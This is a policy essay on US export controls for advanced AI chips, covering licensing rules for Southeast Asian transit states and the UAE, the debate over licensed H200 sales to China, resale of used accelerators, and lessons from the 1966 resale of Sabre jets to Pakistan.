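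### The United Arab Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Holland & Knight list this requirement beside the one for the five countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the UAE requirement is kept from a separate BIS rule of July 2026 and that BIS will normally approve applications. Companies in the five countries get no such presumption of approval, so the UAE requirement does not show that Washington now sees the UAE as a sixth smuggling hub.

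The July rule lists organisations in the UAE that can receive advanced chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis describes three kinds:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies.
- Two Emirati AI companies, whose approval runs out in April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then, a condition the rule does not define.
- Local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies.

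Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. BIS justified the rule partly by the UAE's promises to protect American technology from diversion and partly by the country's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States. The two governments had also agreed on a large AI data-centre project in Abu Dhabi.

The UAE is the clearest example of a government gaining access to chips by making commitments to Washington, and Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to become a template for other partners. With a list of approved buyers, honest companies do not have to wait for a licence on every order. But Malaysia may find it hard to get the same terms, because it is not a major defence partner and good customs enforcement would not make it one.

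The November rule also restores older licence requirements for countries that BIS watches for general security or missile-related reasons. BIS will normally approve applications under these requirements too, so a company in one of those countries can have a better chance of getting a licence than one in Singapore.

### What Malaysian law covers

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, introduced its own control in July 2025. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) requires a permit for such chips to leave or pass through the country. The ministry based the requirement on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Under this clause, anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it, even if it is not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods. According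 to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports*, the ministry said the permit closes gaps while it considers adding the chips to the list.

In November 2026, The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reported that Malaysia's government admits it lacks specific laws against re-exporting chips. The article does not quote an official saying this, and the airport seizures show that customs officers have a law they can use. Most likely, that law is weak in places. The ministry says all exports of the chips need a permit, but the clause it relies on concerns people who know of or suspect misuse. A broker who claims to have suspected nothing might have a defence, much as an American supplier does.

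The larger gap is in controls on chips entering Malaysia and their use there. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times. Customs officers can stop a shipment that has no permit, but the disappearance of servers from a data centre may go unnoticed.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained in Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of importers. The day before, he had urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records of the checks it had made on them.

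Johari's complaint is only partly convincing. Bloomberg and the Financial Times both used trade records to identify Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia, so officials could have looked for the biggest buyers themselves. But trade records miss mislabelled servers and do not show who is using the chips now. Nvidia knows more, because it requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers.

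The new licence should help with future imports. BIS will receive an application from each buyer that needs a licence and monthly reports on the American-owned buyers that do not. If it shared the buyers' names, Malaysian inspectors could visit the sites and count the servers. For chips already in the country, they would still need records from Nvidia or the server makers.

Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed quickly once Washington took notice. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had been re-exported. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that on 19 November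 the deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, promised a review under Malaysian law. By the end of the month the government had told data centres with advanced chips to follow the American rule.

That rapid change supports the argument from leverage, though the change so far consists mostly of promises. The review may also find that some re-exports broke no Malaysian law, because Malaysia did not require permits for them before July 2025. Earthmade, the Californian firm, allegedly sent much of its hardware through Malaysia before then.

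### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but as in the Aperia case, it can prosecute people for lying to suppliers without proving where the servers went. This approach depends on the supplier, because if Dell or Super Micro had not asked who would use the servers, there would have been no false answer to prosecute.

Border checks are less useful in Singapore than in Malaysia because most of the chips that Singapore companies buy never arrive there. Singapore's government therefore has more power over the companies that sign the contracts than over the servers. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, some of it from Taiwan and China.

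Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, according to The Straits Times. American and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed together that year, so the two governments were in contact. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the United States. If these accounts are right, Washington has threatened transit states without always giving them the evidence they need to act.

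Taiwan has a stricter system than either. It requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply.

Chips exported with a permit can still be diverted. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a data centre in Shanghai, and the server maker Gigabyte used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had all the necessary export permits and a signed promise that the buyer would not resell the rack to restricted destinations, and it has asked the customer to explain. If its account is right, Taiwan approved a lawful delivery to Malaysia, and only Malaysia could then have stopped the rack from leaving.

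Taiwan was in Tier 1 under the Diffusion Rule and is not one of the five countries in the November rule, even though prosecutors say the Super Micro servers passed through the company's sites there. The reasons probably include Taiwan's export controls and its place in the supply chain, because requiring a licence for every transfer within Taiwan could hold up the production of Nvidia's chips.

### The costs in Southeast Asia

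Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments affects lawful and unlawful buyers alike. The Independent Singapore, citing the Financial Times, reports that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that they cannot ship their orders. The length of the halt is unclear. The rule does not ban these sales, but Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. A cloud executive said providers had received little guidance on how to apply for the licences they now need to keep renting to Chinese companies.

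Some of the damage began before the rule came out. Bankers told The Straits Times in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost about $1.3 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. These losses came from the scandal and the expectation of new controls, so the five-country licence did not cause all of them.

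Other losses are what Washington intended. The Singapore cloud company Aolani had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the kind of deal the data-centre control is meant to make difficult. Bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for the project after the rule appeared. The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so many more projects could be at risk.

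The expected loss to the Malaysian economy as a whole is modest. In the bank CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so even this would not come close to causing a recession. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effects and said that Malaysia would comply. On 6 December Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

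### Sovereignty and honest buyers

Critics can object that Washington is making other governments enforce American law, but this objection is stronger against the threat of import restrictions than against the licence. The licence governs American technology, and Malaysia is free not to enforce it, just as Singapore declines to. Import restrictions, however, would punish a country for how it uses its own police and customs officers.

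Malaysian leaders have mostly accepted limits on Nvidia's chips while objecting to wider demands. Anwar told Parliament on 1 December that he would not agree to conditions that stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. The five-country licence contains no such condition. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States may be a greater concern for Malaysian sovereignty, because Article 5.2 covers alignment with American export controls. An MP questioned the government about the article in November. If Malaysia has promised to follow those controls, it is less free to ignore them than defenders of the licence suggest.

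David Black, chief executive of the advisory firm BlackBox Research, warns that a total ban on chip exports would push trusted partners towards Beijing. The licence is not a total ban, and Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia for most buyers, so this risk is probably small in the short run. The risk would grow if BIS took months to answer ordinary applications, because data-centre developers would have a reason to plan on using Chinese chips.

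The objection about honest buyers is stronger. A Malaysian bank that wants to run its own AI servers now needs a licence, while an American cloud company operating in Malaysia does not. One reason to treat them differently is that American officials can subpoena the American parent, but the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage. Smugglers could also exploit it by using an intermediary with a real American parent, which is plausible because Hao Global, Earthmade and ALX Solutions were all American firms. The monthly reports would then be the main safeguard, and BIS would have to check them.

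Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the burden on data centres should be light because they ought to know their customers already. His argument is convincing about the work of collecting information, but a company that knows all its customers still has to wait for a licence, and its bank may not lend until it has one. Approving reliable buyers in advance, as BIS has done in the UAE, would help such companies more than lighter paperwork, but BIS has few staff to do it.

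### Why these five

Fedasiuk says Washington chose countries where it knows smugglers tranship chips or Chinese companies rent computing on a large scale. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia are on the list and fit that description well. The White House has said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, and Megaspeed had subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

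Brazil is harder to explain. None of the main public smuggling cases runs through it, and Fedasiuk calls it "the outlier". He suggests that officials may worry about its growing computing capacity and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a business. These are reasons to expect diversion in the future, and they would apply to many other countries.

Some countries with stronger evidence against them are not on the list. C4ADS found small quantities of restricted chips going to China and Hong Kong through India and Vietnam, as well as Malaysia. Fedasiuk says the main question about India has so far been whether its power grid can support data centres, and other markets may need attention later. Before the rule came out, The Information reported that it would also cover Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026),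 but neither was on the final list.

BIS can reply that it had to start with the largest hubs and can add others quickly. A short list is also easier to defend diplomatically, as the protests against the Diffusion Rule showed. But a government that wants to stay off the list needs to know what would put it there, and "higher-than-normal risk" does not specify how many diverted chips are too many.

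## The case for selling older chips legally

Stopping resale is worth the trouble only if the chips ought to stay out of China. Some people doubt this for older chips that are still useful, and would let American firms sell them to China under licence. They argue that the sales would earn money, keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, take customers from Chinese chipmakers and leave smugglers with less to sell.

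The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He told investors in 2025, "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He accepts that national security should set some limits. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly said in January 2026 that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express).

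Huang has an obvious financial interest in these sales, since he estimates China's AI market at $50 billion. He resigned in November 2026 after reports that he had had affairs, including one with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, and returned 11 days later. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, wants to know whether she influenced Nvidia's views on China. But Huang has argued for these sales for years, and his argument deserves an answer regardless of his motives.

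### What legal sales could achieve

The claim about smuggling rests on price. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Licensed chips carry a 25% tariff. For a chip that costs $30,000 outside China, and assuming that Nvidia passes the whole tariff on to the buyer:

Smuggled: $30,000 × 1.5 to 2 = $45,000 to $60,000

Licensed: $30,000 × 1.25 = $37,500

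To compete, a smuggler would have to cut the markup below 25% and still pay for front companies, brokers and false papers, which few would bother to do. But legal sales undercut smugglers only on the models that Washington licenses and for the buyers it approves. A smuggler can still charge whatever buyers will pay for a newer chip, or for an H200 that a blacklisted university wants.

Dependence on Nvidia comes largely from software. Engineers have to rework programs written for Nvidia's chips to run them on Huawei's, so each year of Nvidia sales makes switching harder. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compares this to drug dealing, in which Nvidia would "hook" China and then have power over it.

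Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the comparison. He wrote in January 2026 that China will develop its own chips anyway and that American sales only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. The two men disagree about whether Chinese companies would buy fewer Chinese chips if they could get American ones. That depends partly on Beijing, which can order companies to keep buying Chinese chips. In December 2025 Chinese officials considered a proposal to require every H200 purchase to include a certain proportion of domestic chips, according to Reuters reporting in tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*. Under such a rule, imports would add to domestic chips without replacing them.

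American policy has also been too erratic to make Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it "inconsistent and mercurial". Washington allowed sales of the H20, stopped them in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then approved the better H200 in December. Companies that may lose their American supplier every few months have good reason to keep a Chinese one.

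### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The model must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limits.

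An applicant gets case-by-case review only if it shows that its American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that it will not take factory capacity away from chips for the American market. The second condition became harder to meet in March 2026, when Nvidia restarted production of the H200 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing*, 2026). Nvidia had planned to fill its first Chinese orders, for 40,000 to 80,000 chips, from existing stock. Although the H200 is an old design, making new ones uses memory and factory capacity, both of which Nvidia named as constraints in November 2025, according to VectorShift.

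The rule also caps quantity. For each chip model, the computing power a seller sends to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the model's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000, or a third of the two countries' combined total. The cap stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. But it applies to each model separately, so Nvidia and AMD each have an allowance.

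An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the sale or be controlled by a Chinese company. Its tests can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but they cannot show who will use it.

For that, BIS relies on promises from the recipient. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and secures the building. The applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other countries and confirm that the chips are not for military use. A buyer that rents out the computing needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the model) to anyone the licence does not name. According to FDD (2026), the think tank where Burnham works, Kessler has said that Chinese buyers also had to accept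 inspections, but he did not say whether any had taken place. BIS would need China's cooperation to inspect a data centre there, so these promises are a weaker safeguard than the laboratory test.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views on the draft conditions and then explained those views to American agencies, according to a congressional summary cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commerce Department changed anything as a result. The department says discussing conditions with applicants is normal practice.

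### The tariff and the route through America

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must go there before they go to China. On 14 January the White House put a 25% tariff on imported chips of this class. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include chips for American data centres, research and start-ups. In practice the tariff falls on chips that are only passing through. Baker McKenzie explains that the tariff and the licensing rule together carry out President Trump's December 2025 plan to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

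BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to send the same H200 to China from Singapore or Malaysia, or to sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary there. The policy therefore does not legalise resale, and it may make resale harder to detect, because a Chinese retailer like the one that supplied Northwestern Polytechnical University can now plausibly claim that any H200 it holds came through the licensed route.

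### What China bought in 2026

Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records behind these figures in November and announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens for some sales.

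Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called this "astonishing". But the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list also covers companies whose main business is civilian, so a buyer's being on it does not show that the chips were for the army.

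In July Kessler said that very few of these chips had shipped. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy them but had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities. That worry came partly from the chips' detour through the United States, so the tariff meant to win Washington's support for the sales made Beijing less willing to accept them.

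*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that many chips went to Hong Kong, which cannot power them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources placed in Hong Kong in November would need about 840 megawatts, or 60% of Malaysia's total data-centre capacity.

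Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to October 2026, which would pay for about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. The Hong Kong figure implies many more chips, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales as revenue or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

The Chinese sales were worth only about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue that Nvidia had forecast for that quarter, and the government's 25% share would be at most $600 million. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November, during the 11 days when Huang was out of office.

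Chinese officials apparently agree with Huang that American chips would take customers from Huawei. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that China refused most deliveries because it wants to build demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But if Beijing is willing and able to block these chips, an American licence cannot do much to slow Chinese chipmakers.

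### How old is old enough?

In December 2025 Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described the H200 as one generation behind Nvidia's best. By November 2026 it was two generations behind, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, because Nvidia had moved from Blackwell to Rubin chips. The H200 was still better than anything a Chinese company could make.

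The case for sales has a serious difficulty. To win customers from Huawei, an American chip has to be better than Huawei's, but such a chip gives China something it cannot make for itself. A chip old enough to be harmless would not sell. At best, a licensing policy can allow chips slightly better than the Chinese ones, and it would have to raise the limit as Chinese chips improve. Nvidia had already asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, and the administration did not agree.

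Peak speed is also a poor guide to an old chip's usefulness. Chinese companies bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, which Epoch counts as only 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice what Earthmade allegedly paid for an H100 and its share of the server. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, but its memory is as fast as an H100's, and memory speed often matters more for running a model than for training one. Buyers probably also valued a legal chip with a warranty.

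### Replacing one new chip with several old ones

Suppose a Chinese developer wants the computing power of 1,000 B200s but can buy only H200s. The B200's TPP is about 36,000 and the H200's about 16,000:

36,000 ÷ 16,000 = 2.25 H200s for each B200

The developer needs 2,250 H200s. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum power of 700 watts for an H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200, so the chips alone would draw:

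1,000 B200s × 1,000 watts = 1,000 kilowatts

2,250 H200s × 700 watts = 1,575 kilowatts

The extra 575 kilowatts come to about 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $500,000 a year, less than 1% of the $67.5 million that 2,250 H200s would cost at $30,000 each. Electricity is therefore a minor obstacle unless the site's power supply is limited.

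Networking is more of a problem. At eight chips to a server, the H200s fill 282 servers and the B200s 125. Chips in the same server exchange data over very fast links, but data for other servers crosses a slower network. During training, the chips must keep combining their results, so they all wait for the slowest connection. With more than twice as many servers, the H200 cluster sends more of its traffic over the slower network and has more parts that can fail. The developer may need extra H200s to make up for the lost time.

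Older chips compare better with newer ones on tasks limited by memory speed. An H200 can move 4.8 terabytes of data per second to and from memory, against about 8 for a B200, so about 1,670 H200s would match the memory speed of 1,000 B200s.

The H20 is a much weaker substitute, with about a sixth of the H200's power. Matching 1,000 B200s in peak arithmetic would take around 13,500 H20s in nearly 1,700 servers. A gap that large makes big training runs very awkward, whereas making up for the B200's 2.25-fold advantage over the H200 is mostly a matter of money.

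### Adding to China's total

The House Select Committee on China (2025) used the same reasoning against the H200 sales in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It argued that total computing power matters more to progress in AI than the efficiency of each chip. Epoch's estimates of China's legal, domestic and smuggled supply add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If sellers had delivered all 879,868 approved chips, that total would have grown by nearly half. That increase is larger than Epoch's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China over two years. Approving the full 3.4 million would have almost tripled China's total.

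It is safer to assume that most licensed chips would have added to China's total supply, because Huawei can sell all it makes if Beijing tells companies to buy its chips. Some would have replaced Huawei's or smuggled chips, and a defender of the sales could argue that many would have.

Congress has mostly sided with the critics. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, despite White House opposition to the bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Witnesses at a hearing that month doubted that China would soon overtake the United States in AI but warned that better chips could help its army, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

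Chatham House thinks both sides exaggerate the importance of chips, because developers such as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have made up for weaker hardware with more efficient methods. This weakens the case for a ban but also the case for sales, since a country that can manage with worse chips is harder to make dependent on better ones.

### The H20 ban

The ban on H20 sales from April to July 2025, imposed through a new licence requirement, is the best available test of whether legal supply reduces smuggling.

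Epoch estimates that smugglers brought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, into China during the ban. The Financial Times valued these chips at more than $1 billion. If Nvidia had sold its earlier H20s evenly over about a year, the ban would have deprived China of some 55,000 H100-equivalents in three months, so the reported smuggling came close to replacing them. Epoch also says that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban. Both findings fit the view that buyers turn to smugglers when they cannot buy legally.

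The chips that smugglers sold fit this argument less well. The most sought-after was the B200, which has more than 13 times the peak computing power of an H20 and which Nvidia could not have sold to these buyers before the ban either. The B200 was also just becoming widely available that spring, and the Super Micro shipments that prosecutors date to April and May 2025 allegedly used a network that had started buying a year earlier. Some of those shipments may be part of the Financial Times' total. Smuggling was already large in 2024, when any Chinese company could buy H20s. At least part of the trade would therefore probably have happened without a ban.

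The end of the ban did not bring the legal trade back. In August 2025 Nvidia thought it might sell up to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if politics allowed, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth, because Beijing had begun to impose its own restrictions on the chip. Epoch could not tell whether smuggling then picked up again.

The H20 probably took some customers from smugglers of A100s and H100s, but it did little to reduce demand for the newest chips. The H200 is a much closer substitute for a B200 and might reduce that demand more, but too few H200s reached the mainland to test this.

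Leading open-weight Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, contain numerical patterns suggesting that their developers trained them on newer Blackwell chips, according to a study reported in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. This is not proof of smuggling. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Companies that were renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia had little reason to switch to H200s. Now that BIS has restricted rental too, any effect of legal sales on smuggling may be easier to see.

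### Second-hand accelerators

The January rule is designed for new chips. The same question applies to used chips, and there will be many more of them.

Owners currently have little reason to sell older chips. In November 2025 Nvidia said its customers were fully using their Ampere chips as well as their Hopper and Blackwell ones. The Ampere generation includes the A100, released in 2020, so accelerators can stay useful for five years. Large cloud companies generally assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Owners usually move an ageing accelerator to easier work first, such as running small models. When they no longer want it, they may pass it to a broker who refurbishes and resells it, or to a recycler.

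American controls apply to chips based on their performance, regardless of age. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, just above the main threshold of 4,800, so a used one still needs a licence to go to China, even from a data centre in Malaysia. Selling it within the United States does not require a licence.

An American broker could in theory apply under the January rule, since the A100 is well below its limits. But the applicant has to state how many of the chips have gone to American customers since launch and show that the sale will not take up factory capacity, which Nvidia can do but a firm that buys old servers at auction cannot. The lawful route is therefore open mainly to newly made chips of older designs, although a used chip adds less to the world's computing power than a new one because it already exists.

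The second-hand trade is probably small while every generation of chip is in full use, but it could grow quickly. Epoch's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of those chips will reach retirement around 2030. If owners resold only a tenth of the 22 million, that would be 2.2 million, more than China's entire supply in 2025. The sellers would be thousands of data centres and brokers, many of which have never dealt with Nvidia.

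Smugglers already handle older models, if the charges over A100s in the Florida and Earthmade cases are right. Used chips are cheaper, so a small broker can afford to trade in them, and each may have had several owners before the broker buys it. Governments could license these sales, ask manufacturers to buy the chips back, or require owners to destroy them, as armies do with some surplus weapons.

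## Does a supplier's control survive the first sale? Evidence from arms transfers

Rich armies have long sold equipment that is out of date for them but still useful to others, and the buyers can sell it again. The same problem will soon arise with used chips from data centres. Past arms sales bear on the case for targeting suppliers, because obligations on Nvidia or Super Micro can stop resale only if a seller keeps some control over a buyer after delivery.

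People disagree about how much control a supplier keeps after the first sale. Defenders of supplier controls point out that a seller can forbid resale in the contract, and can refuse spare parts and future orders to a buyer that resells anyway. Sceptics answer that once the buyer has the goods, the seller has only a written promise. Even when the US government sells arms, ownership normally passes to the foreign buyer as soon as the goods leave their point of origin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. After that, control depends on the buyer's promise and on whether the buyer still wants something the seller can withhold.

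### The Sabre jets

In 1966, F-86 Sabre fighter jets that West Germany had sold to Iran turned up in Pakistan, which was under an American arms embargo. Canada had built the American-designed jets and sold them to West Germany on the condition that West Germany not resell them without Canada's consent. India's foreign minister, Swaran Singh, explained this to the lower house of the Indian parliament in a debate recorded in Lok Sabha's *Supply of Sabre Jets to Pakistan* (1966).

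Washington had pressed West Germany to buy new American weapons, which left the West German army with tanks, aircraft and ammunition it no longer needed, according to *Waffen aus Deutschland?* (Gray, 2016), a history of the country's arms exports. Bonn had offered Pakistan 75 Sabres in 1963. But when India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the United States stopped arming both, and a year later it still did not plan to resume supplying lethal weapons (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan*, 1966). West Germany also had a policy of sending no arms to "areas of tension".

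Iran looked like a safe customer because it seemed stable and belonged to a Western-backed alliance, although Pakistan belonged to it too. In early 1966 the West German armed forces sold Iran 90 Sabre fighter jets. Iranian military officials signed an end-user certificate, a buyer's promise not to pass the goods on. The head of the trade department at the West German foreign ministry saw no reason to doubt the promise, and Canada agreed to the sale on the same understanding.

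India had warned the governments involved. In late 1965 it heard that Pakistan was trying to buy West German arms through third countries, and Bonn assured it that no such sale was happening. In January 1966 the Indian ambassador in Tehran told senior Iranian officials that the Sabres might end up in Pakistan, and India soon sent Bonn a formal note. Bonn and Ottawa both replied that the contract forbade such a transfer.

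Within months the jets were in Pakistan. India estimated that between 60 and 90 had arrived, while Gray puts the number at half of the 90. Iran said it had sent them for repairs and servicing because it had no facilities. Singh told parliament he doubted that Pakistan had the facilities either. One member, Onkar Lal Berwa, asked whether Indian experts would check that the aircraft going back to Iran were the same ones and not empty shells. Singh replied only that other countries were sovereign. Berwa's concern is also relevant to AI chips, since prosecutors allege that the Super Micro conspirators used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

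West Germany told India in September 1966 that all but a few of the jets had returned to Iran. India then received reports that they had gone back to Pakistan, according to Lok Sabha's *Reported Sale of Military Materials by West Germany to Pakistan* (1967). By July 1967 India's new foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, thought it no longer mattered where the jets were parked, since Pakistan could use them whenever it wanted. Pakistan used them in its 1971 war with India, according to StratPost's *How an ex-Nazi arms dealer sold fighters to India and Pakistan*.

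### Did the supplier want to know?

The Sabre case is strong evidence against supplier controls only if the supplier was deceived. The sale went through Merex, a company run by Gerhard Mertins, a former German officer. StratPost, which draws on several books about the arms trade, reports that Luftwaffe officers flew the jets to Tehran and that Iranian pilots in Pakistani uniforms flew them on from there. Mertins's admiring biographer claimed that West German intelligence had asked Mertins to set up the company.

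At a hearing in April 1967, Senator Stuart Symington told Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, that people in the American government were confident Bonn had known the jets were going to Pakistan, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. McNamara did not believe the sale had happened that way and knew of no West German effort to mislead Washington. West German prosecutors later charged Mertins with breaking the embargo. A court cleared him in 1975 after seeing evidence that the government had at least been aware of the transfer, and he won DM 5 million in compensation.

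Gray's documents suggest that the foreign ministry believed Iran. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence service withheld what it knew from the diplomats. West Germany had used a similar cover story itself in 1964, when it disguised a delivery of 150 tanks to Israel as a shipment to Italy for modernisation. Arab newspapers found out within months.

India used such methods too. In 1966 it bought 28 surplus German naval fighters from Merex, which were shipped on a vessel officially bound for Italy. The first asking price was a fifth of what India had paid Britain for the same type of aircraft six years earlier. Surplus arms are tempting because they are cheap, and an Indian admiral described these jets as "practically new".

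Canada is a better test than West Germany because nobody has shown that its government knew where the jets were going. Its right of consent did not keep the 90 Sabres out of Pakistan, but it let Canada refuse Bonn's request to sell Iran a second batch. West Germany also became more careful. Its officials reacted coolly to an Iranian request for 400 to 600 tanks, and in 1968 the foreign ministry blocked a sale of new Leopard tanks, partly because it feared some would end up in Pakistan. But Bonn still gave Iran DM 22 million to modernise an arms factory, and it later approved the sale of patrol boats and a submarine. The suppliers never got the jets back, and Iran faced only modest consequences for passing them on.

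### Consent before any retransfer

Under section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the American government may now sell a weapon only if the buyer agrees not to give anyone else ownership or possession of it without the president's prior consent. The president may not consent unless the United States would itself send the weapon to the new recipient. If the weapon is a significant one that still works, each new recipient must also promise in writing not to pass it on without American consent.

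The section dates from the Foreign Military Sales Act of October 1968, two years after the Sabres reached Pakistan. Congress was mostly writing an existing practice into law, since American officials already had the right to block resales under their sales agreements. McNamara mentioned "our right to prevent such sales" at the 1967 hearing. In June 1968, as Gray recounts, the US embassy in Bonn reported that a West German official was upset because Washington had blocked the sale of surplus recovery vehicles to Ecuador. He argued that a country that bought so much American equipment must also have the right to get rid of it.

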